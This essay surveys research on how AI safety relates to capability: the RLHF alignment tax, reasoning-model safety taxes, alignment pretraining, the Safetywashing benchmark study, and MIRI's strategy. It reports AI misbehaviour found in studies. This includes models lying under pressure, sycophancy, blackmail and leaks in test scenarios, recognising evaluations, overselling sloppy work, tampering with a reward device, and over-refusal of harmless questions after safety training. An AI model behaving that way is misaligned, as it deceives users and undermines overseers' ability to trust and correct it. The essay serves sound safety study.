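| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading combined with arithmetic) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
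| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Ouyang and colleagues called these losses an alignment tax. They reduced it by continuing some of the original pretraining on text prediction while the model learned from the reward model. Contractors liked the results about as much as before. Increasing the penalty for drifting did not work as well. In tests on the smallest model, even a hundred times the usual penalty did not remove the losses.

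Mixing in pretraining data only partly repaired the losses, and it doubled the training time. Without worked examples in the prompt, the DROP score fell from 27.5 to 13.1 and recovered only to 15.2. Even so, all the alignment training for the final model took less than 2 per cent of the compute that OpenAI had used to pretrain GPT-3.

Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for OpenAI's customers at the time, investing in aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones. That gives a company a commercial reason to do alignment research, and is also why critics came to see RLHF as capability research.

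### Did RLHF research speed up commercial AI?

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot trained with RLHF, in November 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users in January 2023. Some people who were worried about AI risk concluded that alignment researchers had removed an obstacle to selling AI. Paul Christiano, first author on the 2017 paper, who had left OpenAI in 2021, answered them in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023).

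He justified the research by arguing that alignment researchers need basic solutions before they can work productively on harder problems. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, need the same methods. Researchers can also learn more about how a method fails by building it than by arguing about it.

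Christiano thought RLHF had sped up AI only slightly. In his view, it was not yet very important to companies' earnings, imitating good answers worked nearly as well, and other people would have developed the method anyway as it became more valuable. He guessed that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. He also thought that avoiding RLHF would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, and then to invest more abruptly once they noticed what it could do.

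One critic replied that RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. He also pointed out that no laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system in the meantime, except Anthropic, which had many of the same people. Christiano answered that ChatGPT owed more to its free and convenient chat interface and to improvements in the underlying model than to RLHF. He expected training on good sample conversations instead would have had a very similar effect.

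Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, became notorious for hostile replies in February 2023. An outsider guessed that Microsoft had not used RLHF, and the critic, relying on that guess, took the replies as a sign that the alternatives to RLHF were not good enough to sell. Another participant thought Microsoft had implemented its alternative badly, since Sydney repeated itself more than older models that also lacked RLHF. Without knowing how Microsoft trained Sydney, nobody could conclude much from the comparison.

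The two sides' estimates were closer than their dispute suggests. Christiano guessed that the whole ChatGPT release had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, and the critic guessed eight to sixteen weeks, though neither had a way to measure it.

Their disagreement is largely about what would have happened without the early research. Christiano has to assume that other developers would soon have adopted RLHF or found a good substitute. In that case, his work gave both businesses and alignment researchers only a short head start, so he must also assume that the head start helped safety more than business. That is plausible for the years before 2022, when hardly anyone was making money from chatbots.

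The critics have to assume that companies had no close substitute for RLHF and would have been slow to develop it themselves, and that safety research would have lost little by waiting. Christiano conceded much of this last point. Most of the follow-up work he had hoped for did not succeed with models like GPT-3, and he had underestimated the model size that debate would need by a factor of about a hundred. Researchers could have spent those years on approaches that suited smaller models, which he found the most compelling argument that the early work had little impact.

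That concession also supports the idea that some safety research depends on capability. Christiano recalls that a trial of RLHF on the language models of mid-2017 did not look promising enough to continue. Better models later made the method practical, and its successors needed still better ones. In the margin model, this means that *b*, the safety progress that comes with each unit of capability, is above zero, but it does not show that *b* is large enough to make faster development safer.

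Another commenter tentatively suggested that safety researchers could have left RLHF to companies, which needed it for their products, and studied the problems it would not solve, such as a model that learns to win approval instead of doing what people want. Christiano cannot easily dismiss this suggestion, because it follows from his own claim that others would have built RLHF anyway. His best reply is that researchers understand those remaining problems better once they have a working system. He also warned against treating progress on RLHF as progress on alignment. People may misjudge the consequences of what a model does, and a model might behave well only until it is too late to correct it.

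### OpenAI's "false dichotomy"

In February 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* described how the company intended to develop artificial general intelligence, which it defined as AI systems generally smarter than humans. OpenAI said that safety and capabilities often have to advance together, that it is "a false dichotomy to talk about them separately", and that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. It gave the shift from GPT-3 to InstructGPT and ChatGPT as an early example of making models more aligned.

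InstructGPT supports the claim that capability and alignment can advance together. But even if safety researchers need a capable model to study, they may not need the next one right away. A laboratory could stop at its strongest existing model and keep doing safety work on it. OpenAI's argument is therefore a good reason to give safety researchers access to the best models, but a weaker reason to keep building better ones at full speed.

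OpenAI attached the condition that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress must increase, but safety can keep falling behind even while that ratio rises. In the earlier example, a laboratory's capability research adds 20 points every six months and its safety research adds 5, a ratio of 0.25. If safety research doubles its pace to 10 points, the ratio rises to 0.5, but the safeguards still fall behind by 10 points every six months. For safety to catch up, the ratio has to exceed the amount of safety that each unit of capability requires. OpenAI did not specify what ratio this would take or how to measure either kind of progress.

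In the same statement, OpenAI said it might at some point be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit how fast they increase their compute. *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compared the company to an oil firm that keeps pumping while promising to handle climate change well at some indefinite later date. OpenAI did not specify what would trigger a slowdown, so it could always decide that the time had not come.

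OpenAI also uses releases for safety research. *How we think about safety and alignment* describes learning from repeated deployment as well as from theory, because the company does not expect theory alone to predict every problem. Deployment does reveal failures that laboratory tests miss, but learning this way requires OpenAI to keep launching products.

### When safety training makes models worse at reasoning

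Training on human feedback made InstructGPT worse at reading and translation. Later work has looked at reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 examples of refusing harmful requests. One set of examples contained short, fixed refusals. The other, SafeChain, contained long chains of reasoning that ended in a refusal. The researchers measured the model's average accuracy on three mathematics and science tests, and the share of harmful requests it answered harmfully.

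| Model | Reasoning accuracy (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| With short refusals added | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| With SafeChain added | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Training on short refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers, but left the model worse at reasoning than before it had any reasoning training. SafeChain harmed reasoning much less, but it also reduced harmful answers much less. The table also shows that reasoning training more than tripled the rate of harmful answers. A laboratory that adds capability first may therefore have to restore safety that the model had before.

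SafeChain reported that training on its data improved some reasoning scores, but Huang and colleagues could not confirm this. The effect seems to depend on how well the data matches the model. A DeepSeek model lost only one point on a science test after training on SafeChain's examples, which came from another DeepSeek model. However, the model's rate of harmful answers fell only from 50.7 to 42.1 per cent. Huang and colleagues guessed that data that looks familiar to a model does less damage to its reasoning.

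*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested that guess by rewriting safety examples to resemble the model's own outputs. Training on the rewritten examples instead of the originals improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2 per cent for the short refusals and 21.2 per cent for another dataset, while maintaining safety. Reasoning suffered more when the data was further from the model's usual outputs. Much of the tax may therefore come from making a model imitate an unfamiliar style rather than from teaching it to refuse.

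*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained models on safety and reasoning together. At each step, the method calculates the parameter changes that would improve safety and those that would improve reasoning. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety change that would harm reasoning. Suppose a model has only two parameters, plotted as a point on a plane, and moving right improves reasoning while moving one unit left and two units up improves safety. The method keeps only the upward move, which improves safety without affecting reasoning. This holds only for small steps, so reasoning can still get somewhat worse over a long training run.

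The method greatly raised average safety scores with little or no loss of general ability, which Sun and colleagues measured using tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge.

| Model size | Safety before | Safety after | General ability before | General ability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 31.0 | 82.7 | 45.9 | 47.4 |
| 7 billion | 44.0 | 92.8 | 65.5 | 64.8 |
| 14 billion | 65.8 | 94.3 | 73.4 | 73.8 |

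The gains in general ability are too small to show that safety training makes models smarter, particularly since the training also included mathematics and coding problems. But competing methods lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score by up to 5.6 points. On DeepSeek's R1, which has 671 billion parameters, the new method lowered the score on a broad test of knowledge by 1.3 points. Leaving out the reasoning problems lowered mathematics and coding scores without making the model safer overall. These results favour training for ability and safety together over adding safety at the end.

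These scores don't measure how often the models refuse harmless requests. Sun and colleagues tested this with questions that only look dangerous. The original model refused 4.7 per cent of them and the safety-trained one refused 47.7 per cent. The safety-trained model appears to be the one behind the 7-billion-parameter results in the table, since its safety scores are identical. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced refusals to 22.3 per cent, still almost five times the original rate. A customer with an innocent question about poisons might well notice a refusal more than a one-point drop in the model's mathematics score.

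*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss of general performance that safety training inevitably causes. The newer results suggest that "inevitably" is too strong. The size of the tax depends heavily on the method, and a hurried laboratory may not spend the research time needed to find a method that sacrifices little performance.

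### Building alignment into pretraining

All these methods change a model after pretraining, when it has already learned most of what it knows. A developer can also choose pretraining data to improve alignment. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters to test whether text about AI in the training data affects a model's behaviour. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For the other two, they added about 1 per cent of synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories, to ordinary text. These documents showed AI systems in high-stakes situations, behaving well in one model's data and badly in the other's.

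The researchers then described situations to the models and had them choose between two actions, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving someone or seeking power. The model trained on ordinary data chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time. Filtering lowered this to 31 per cent, and the stories of good behaviour lowered it to 9 per cent. The stories of bad behaviour raised it to 51 per cent.

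The synthetic documents covered the same kinds of situation as these questions, so the models might have learned little more than the right answers. Tice and colleagues therefore also tested the models on a second set of questions, for which they wrote no documents. Good examples still reduced misaligned choices on this set from 40 to 6 per cent, while bad examples made no difference.

The benefit also persisted after all four models went through the same post-training, the stage in which developers teach a pretrained model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary data chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on good examples. Average performance on seven capability tests fell by at most four percentage points.

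This does not show that pretraining is a better stage for alignment than post-training in general. The post-training data dealt mostly with misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while the test was about AI systems escaping control. Post-training aimed at the same problem might have closed much of the gap. The models were also small, and picking the right option in a described situation is much easier than behaving well during a long task.

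Other experiments look at misuse, where the two approaches are easier to compare. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), it was much harder, straight after pretraining, to get harmful answers from models with safety built into their pretraining data. After all the models had also trained on refusals, they looked about equally safe, with almost no successful attacks. The researchers consider this result falsely reassuring for models whose safety comes only from the later training.

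*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) found such a hidden difference. The researchers taught models to assess the safety of their own responses. The share of unsafe content that models caught was more than ten percentage points higher when they learned this in both pretraining and post-training than when they learned it only in post-training. When the researchers then attacked the models by retraining them, the habit faded quickly in models that had learned it only in post-training and lasted longer in the others. This durability matters most if someone steals a model or a company lets outsiders download it.

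Pretraining alignment would also give some protection before a newly pretrained model has had any other safety training. But a laboratory would have to decide what good behaviour looks like before its most expensive training run, and correcting a mistake could mean repeating the run. Tice and colleagues found that adding the good examples only in the last tenth of the training before post-training gave most of the benefit, so a developer can partly avoid this problem by trying several versions on one existing model.

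## The Safetywashing study

RLHF is only one technique. Researchers can study more generally how far safety depends on capability by comparing many models on many benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to rank models. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues, mostly at the non-profit Center for AI Safety, asked whether benchmarks presented as measures of safety measure anything beyond general capability. If these benchmarks don't, a company can get a higher "safety" score by training a larger model and report it as progress on safety.

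The researchers call this safetywashing, or presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. It need not be deliberate. People tend to count work by well-known safety teams as safety research whatever it contains, and grant applicants have a reason to describe capability work in terms of safety. The researchers instead want to apply Bostrom's principle to models and pursue progress that improves safety more than it improves everything else.

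### One score for capability

Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 openly available chat models on twelve capability tests, ranging from school mathematics to medical exams. They rescaled the scores on each test to the same average and spread so that no test would dominate.

They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the columns that spreads the models out most. Models that are good at mathematics are usually also good at medicine and common sense, so this sum works as a measure of general capability. It accounted for 70.8 per cent of the variation in the chat models' scores and 78.3 per cent of the variation among 27 base models, which have only been pretrained.

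Finally, the researchers ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, with higher scores meaning safer, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. They did the same with training compute in place of capability for the 21 chat models whose compute they could estimate. A correlation of 100 per cent means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −100 per cent means one is the reverse of the other.

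For comparison, American students' mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5 per cent. The capability tests' average correlation with each other was 67.5 per cent. Ren and colleagues called correlations below 40 per cent low.

### Which safety tests rise with capability

The table shows results for the chat models, in per cent.

| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
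|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on supervising stronger AI) | 88.8 | 91.6 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2 | 81.6 |
| ANLI | Answers questions written to fool older models | 81.5 | 86.1 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2 | 83.1 |
| MT-Bench | Gives good answers in conversation | 78.7 | 79.8 |
| Chatbot Arena | Gives answers that users prefer | 62.1 | 61.5 |
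| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 33.2 | 34.2 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 28.5 | 2.8 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to get round its safeguards | −31.4 | −15.2 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids ruthless behaviour in text games | −49.9 | −31.6 |
| Sycophancy | Does not repeat the user's opinions back | −66.8 | −66.8 |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5 | −91.1 |

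About half of all the safety tests correlated highly with capability. More capable models were better at recognising what is ethical, but they flattered users more and behaved worse in games. A test's research field was a poor guide to whether its scores rose with capability. ANLI and the jailbreak tests both belong to "adversarial robustness", but only ANLI scores rose with capability. WMDP scores fell as capability rose because WMDP is a knowledge test with inverted scores.

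Sometimes the scoring rule makes the difference. A well-calibrated model is right 70 per cent of the time when it is 70 per cent confident. One common measure, the Brier score, adds a penalty for bad calibration to a penalty for uncertain answers. For a model that is equally confident in every answer, it is

(confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy),

and lower is better. A model that is 60 per cent confident and right 60 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. A model that is always certain and right 90 per cent of the time is overconfident but scores 0.10. Across the chat models, good Brier scores had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. When the researchers measured calibration error alone, the figure was 20.1 per cent.

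### Five invented models

Suppose five models take a capability test, a truthfulness test made up of factual questions, and a test of how often they lie under pressure.

| Model | Capability | Truthfulness | Lies under pressure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 38 |
| B | 35 | 42 | 44 |
| C | 50 | 54 | 40 |
| D | 65 | 66 | 36 |
| E | 80 | 78 | 42 |

The truthfulness score here is 14 plus 0.8 times capability, so the two rankings are identical. The ranking by lies is uncorrelated with capability. A company that replaces C with E can correctly report that its truthfulness score has risen from 54 to 78. But the formula gives exactly that rise for E's 30 extra points of capability, and E lies slightly more often than C.

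Suppose the company keeps model C and gives it new training that raises its truthfulness score to 62. If its capability is still 50, the formula predicts a score of 54, and the other 8 points are progress separate from capability. If the training also raised its capability to 60, the formula predicts 62, so there is no separate progress.

### What the correlations leave open

A high correlation may mean that a safety test mainly measures capability, or that capability brings that kind of safety. The two can be hard to tell apart. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models write plans for robots, for example to put down a knife with a child nearby. A plan counted as safe only if it worked and avoided danger. The share of safe plans was very close to the share of all plans that worked multiplied by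 the share of all plans that avoided danger.

The share of workable plans rose from 0.5 per cent for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to 52.5 per cent for one with 405 billion, while danger avoidance rose only from 41.4 to 52.0 per cent. Multiplying the two figures for each model gives a safety score that rises from about 0.2 to 27 per cent, almost entirely because the larger model produces more workable plans. By the same arithmetic, the share of plans that would work and cause harm rises from about 0.3 to 25 per cent, so the larger model is also far more able to hurt someone despite its better safety score.

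Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good. A test that scored models by tossing coins would have a correlation near zero. Chance could also affect the study's own results, since two unrelated rankings of 26 models will often have a correlation of 20 per cent in either direction, and occasionally one of nearly 40 per cent. Eight of the study's 26 models are also different sizes of Qwen 1.5, so they are hardly independent.

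Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, encountered this problem with tests of AI agents. Among seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless behaviour seemed worse at refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −64 per cent. Among 18 models, the correlation was 2 per cent. They also found that answering "unsafe" every time beat five of 21 real models on a popular score for R-Judge, a test of whether models can spot unsafe behaviour in records of other agents' actions.

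The tests with low correlations also do not form a common measure of safety. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) checked this using data from *Safetywashing* and found that many of these tests barely correlate with each other, apart from the three jailbreak tests. They may measure several separate properties, or some may measure very little.

The correlations also don't predict the effect of a single project. Across models, people prefer the answers of more capable ones, yet InstructGPT's training made contractors like its answers much more while lowering its scores on several capability tests, a loss known as an alignment tax. A project can therefore raise human preference while reducing some capabilities, even if the two usually rise together.

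### Recommendations and replies

Ren and colleagues want anyone who proposes a safety benchmark to report its correlation with capability, and to design benchmarks where that correlation is low. They want developers to claim safety progress only when safety has improved more than the gain in capability would predict. Researchers could in principle get the same protection by always comparing methods on one fixed model, but Ren and colleagues point out that such norms have tended to erode once a benchmark becomes popular.

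They also advise safety researchers to work on problems that will remain as models become more capable. If a test captures a real safety property and scores on it rise with capability, later models will probably improve on it anyway. In *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post about the study, they add that the ideal is to find training methods that make as many safety properties as possible improve with capability. Researchers would therefore start with the safety problems that capability gains don't solve, and aim to find training methods that make those gains help solve them.

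One reader of the post objected that more capable models tend to be newer and so may have had more safety work, in which case a high correlation would partly reflect that work. A company could also lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing which models to include. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations are not causal and may not hold for future models, but he defended them as a practical starting point and thought they made most sense among models trained in similar ways.

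The study contains evidence that training matters. Among base models, the correlation between capability and resistance to human-written jailbreaks was −79.2 per cent, compared with −31.4 per cent among chat models. Weak base models may appear resistant only because they cannot write a useful harmful answer, but chat training seems to have weakened the correlation.

Another reader asked about the slope, the number of points a safety score rises for each point of capability. If five models score 50.0, 50.1, 50.2, 50.3 and 50.4 in order of capability, the correlation is perfect but the difference is too small for a company to advertise. The researcher conceded that the study had paid little attention to the slope. The slope matters for the margin model, where *b* is the safety gained per unit of capability. A correlation measures how regularly safety rises with capability, not how much it rises,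 so even a correlation of 100 per cent cannot show that *b* is larger than *r*, the safety that each unit of capability requires.

Ren and colleagues go further and call alignment theory "counterproductive" as a guide to research on today's AI, but their data do not support so broad a conclusion. Their "alignment" tests measure how highly people, or AI judges standing in for them, rate a model's answers, and a model that hid its aims could score very well. Ren and colleagues themselves say that current benchmarks fail to capture the rare, dangerous cases that theorists worry about. The finding is a reason not to use these tests as evidence of alignment, but it provides little evidence about whether the theorists are right.

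### Newer models and tests

Later studies agree that models which do well on one capability test tend to do well on others, but they disagree about how much of the variation a single number can explain. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) attributes 75 per cent of the variation among 156 models to one factor. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites separate analyses that found three and eight factors. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the main component explains about half the variation on newer tests.

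Epoch AI, a research group, offers two explanations for such a component. There may be one underlying ability, or developers may be improving many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. If the second explanation is right, scores on a safety test could rise with capability only because developers also trained for it, and would stop rising if developers stopped doing so.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), by Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, came from the same team as *Safetywashing* and followed that paper's advice by testing honesty in a way that does not reward knowledge. The test first put a model in a situation that gave it a reason to make a false statement, then asked it about the same fact neutrally, three times, to find out what it believed. A statement that contradicted the model's own belief counted as a lie. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 87.3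 per cent with accuracy and −59.9 per cent with honesty. A reader of the Center for AI Safety's *AISN 49 Superintelligence Strategy*, which summarised the results, replied that capable models may just be better at playing whatever role a prompt implies. That is a fair objection to the word "lie", but the false statement would mislead a customer either way.

Most of the other recent results also find capability and safety coming apart:

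| Source | Models compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 21 models from 2024–25, later 40 | Capability had a −44 per cent correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, but only −16 per cent in the larger group |
| *The MASK Benchmark* | 27 models | More compute went with more accuracy and less honesty |
| Zhang and colleagues | 18 open models | Planning improved about six times as fast with size as danger avoidance |

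*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test of how models apply human rights to people's lives, includes much newer models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher on capability than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but slightly worse on harm. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest capability score by a wide margin, but it was barely safer than Kimi K2.6, which scored more than a point lower on capability.

One exception is *LPS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers. Models that followed instructions better were generally also safer, perhaps because their developers had done more safety training too. Sycophancy may also be starting to improve with capability, as *Safetywashing* predicted it eventually would. TruthfulQA scores had done the same after getting worse with size in early models. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that Google's larger Gemini 2.5 model was more sycophantic than the smaller one (1.94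 against 1.71), but that in the next generation the larger models were slightly less sycophantic (1.46 against 1.53). Both sizes had improved, so Google may have changed its training.

A model's safety seems to depend a good deal on who trains it. Wang and colleagues found that, among models from the same developer, the correlations between capability and safety varied in sign and averaged close to zero, while models of similar capability from different developers differed in safety. In late 2025, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reported a similar difference between developers on a public dashboard that scores capability and risk separately. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on capability and ninth on safety, while Claude Opus 4.5 ranked second on capability and first on safety. A laboratory can evidently make choices that improve safety without giving up much capability.

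### What a laboratory would have to measure

A model can be safer than other models and still not be safe enough. Suppose an agent makes a harmful mistake in 1 per cent of its tasks and does 100 tasks a day. Its successor makes harmful mistakes in only 0.5 per cent of its tasks, but is so useful that it does 1,000 a day. Its safety score is better, but the number of harmful mistakes has risen from one a day to five. The successor may also be able to make worse mistakes.

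To show that a method improves safety by more than it adds danger, a laboratory could train two copies of one model, one with the method and one without it, and test both for safety and capability. The differences between their scores would give Δ*S* and Δ*C*, the two changes in the margin model. The laboratory would also have to estimate *r*, which no benchmark measures. Refusing 95 per cent of requests for help with a pathogen may be enough for a model that knows little biology but far too little for one that could guide a novice through the work.

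To show that safety will still be ahead when the next model arrives, the laboratory would need to take the same measurements on models of several sizes trained in the same way. It could then predict the next model's failure rate before training it and check the prediction afterwards. If the model failed more often than predicted, the laboratory would have a reason to wait before training another.

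All of this depends on tests that reflect how models behave in use. AEI's *AI has been a race to the bottom towards alignment* reports that several companies' models improved markedly during 2025 on Petri, an AI auditor that tries to provoke misbehaviour. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, welcomed Petri as "an alignment metric to hill-climb on". But Anthropic has found signs in some audits that models recognise they are being tested, and it cannot rule out subtler cases. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that do sloppy work and oversell it, particularly on hard tasks whose results are difficult to check. A laboratory would therefore have to compare its test results with a sample of real work that people have checked carefully.

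Outsiders could judge a laboratory's claim to be ahead only if it published these results. According to *The perilous state of frontier AI*, Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that frontier laboratories consistently report capability benchmarks but omit most safety benchmarks.

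## Safety first: MIRI and LawZero

Two non-profit organisations have tried to do safety work before, or apart from, the race to build more capable AI. The older is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose leaders now want a global halt. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky later decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. From 2013 it concentrated on mathematical research on aligning machines that did not exist yet.

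### Why MIRI wanted theory first

MIRI (2015) argued that trial and error, which had worked well in AI research, would not be enough for machines smarter than people. In one of its examples, an experiment from 2002, two researchers used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One design did not use the capacitors that a human engineer would have used. It used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Testing the design in a simulation would not have revealed the problem, because nobody would have thought to simulate radio reception. MIRI concluded that developers of very capable systems need to understand why a search will produce only acceptable solutions, and cannot rely on test results alone.

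MIRI tried to find out which theory was missing by asking what researchers could not solve even if the task were much easier. Suppose someone has a computer the size of Jupiter and wants it to make as much diamond as possible. If the task were a game with a score, researchers would know how to solve it by brute force. The computer would treat every program up to some length as a hypothesis about the game and discard those that disagreed with its observations. It would then choose the actions that the remaining programs predicted would score highest, giving more weight to simpler programs. It could do this without examining what was going on inside any hypothesis. However, if the computer could reach the device that keeps the score, its best plan would probably be to tamper with that device.

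The computer would receive no score for the number of diamonds, so it would have to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world and check how they were bonded. It would also have to keep pursuing the same goal after learning that atoms consist of smaller particles. Nobody knew how to write such a program for a computer of any size.

MIRI compared the case for early alignment theory with the history of computer chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could in principle play perfectly. It took another 46 years of work to produce Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion. Deep Blue did not search every possible game, but its designers needed the concepts in Shannon's paper. The comparison is a good argument for doing some theory early, but it also suggests that theory may take decades to become useful, even for a problem with exact rules like the one Shannon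 had.

MIRI also chose problems that people could not safely leave to AI, because it is hard to trust an unreliable reasoner to design reliable reasoning. Lead-then-align, by contrast, relies on AI systems to do much of the alignment work.

### Agent foundations and the secret programme

MIRI called its mathematical research "agent foundations". A real AI system is part of the world it acts on and smaller than that world, so it cannot hold a complete model of it. It also has to reason about itself, and its parts may work against each other. Textbook theory leaves out these problems because it treats the system as separate from its environment, sending actions in and receiving observations back. One result of MIRI's research was logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

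MIRI's *2018 Update* explained that such results were meant to bring about "deconfusion", not to serve as engineering tools. Deconfusion means reaching the point where people can think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. For example, the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about infinity, but a student today can learn the concepts that cleared up the confusion. MIRI thought that people were still confused in this way about ideas such as "optimisation" and "aiming" a machine at a goal, and that researchers could not yet state the alignment problem precisely.

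In 2017 MIRI added a programme that tested ideas by building software. In the most ambitious part, it looked for an alternative to gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors. It wanted a method just as widely applicable but easier to understand and direct. MIRI did not expect to make current systems much safer, because it thought advanced AI built on similar principles would be too opaque to align. If MIRI was right, a laboratory might have had to replace the methods behind all its products, which would have been an enormous safety tax.

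MIRI kept most of this research secret by default because it worried that insights into alignment could also advance capabilities. It used two pieces of mathematics to show why this danger was hard to judge in advance. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers. If a number lies between 2 and 3, for example, its square root lies between 1.41 and 1.74. This guards against rounding errors but does not make computers faster. Probability theory cannot recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to the discovery of methods that can. An insight into alignment could likewise do little for capabilities or be central to advancing them, and MIRI did not expect to know which until years later.

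Secrecy also helped MIRI's researchers, who had been avoiding ideas that might advance capability and reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. MIRI expected secrecy to reduce outside feedback and make it harder to attract staff and donors. It also leaves outsiders little basis for judging why the programme failed.

### From research to a halt

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the secret project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He meant that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. They gave up partly because progress was too slow, given how soon advanced AI might arrive. Soares did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the underlying theory. Some researchers left, while others tried to rescue the project.

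MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan, and in 2023 changed its priorities to policy and public communication. In its January 2024 strategy, MIRI said it was very unlikely that alignment researchers would make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. In an autumn 2023 poll, its researchers' median forecast was that artificial general intelligence would arrive in nine years. Policymakers and the public had also taken warnings of extinction more seriously than MIRI had predicted. MIRI still thought an international halt was improbable, but less so than a technical solution in time. In May 2024, *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) gave the objective as persuading major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

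MIRI still wanted safety to come first, but it now wanted governments to create the time its researchers lacked. In June 2024 it parted with its agent foundations team. A newsletter reader asked why an organisation that wanted a pause would stop supporting the research a pause is for. The reply on MIRI's behalf was that it still sponsored some alignment research, but its leaders had too little hope in agent foundations to keep funding it. Abram Demski, a team member, was still looking for money in August, when he wrote *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024).

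The reader had a point, because a halt makes AI safer when it later arrives only if somebody uses the time. Soares and Yudkowsky propose using it to enhance human intelligence first. That makes the halt very long, and it leaves open whether the more able researchers would benefit from starting with decades of earlier theory.

### Belrose's argument from feedback

In a 2023 online debate about pausing AI, the AI researcher Nora Belrose drew a different lesson from MIRI's history. She argued that nobody gets a complex system right on the first attempt, and that engineers make progress by observing a fault, trying a correction and seeing whether it works. A pause, she said, would force alignment researchers to test every idea on models no stronger than GPT-4, the best model at the time. Anthropic has made a related case for studying alignment on frontier models.

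Belrose treated the years before GPT-3 as a trial run of a pause. Alignment researchers then had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study, so they produced theory, philosophical arguments and a few toy experiments. She gave three examples of how badly this went:

- MIRI had admitted failure.
- Stuart Russell's research on "assistance games", in which a machine has to work out what a person wants, had come to seem mostly irrelevant to modern AI.
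- The central argument of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had aged poorly.

She thought the period might even have done harm by spreading misleading ideas, such as the claim that advanced AI will rigidly maximise a single goal. Once capable language models existed, researchers quickly developed practical ways to train them, including learning from human feedback and having models criticise each other's answers.

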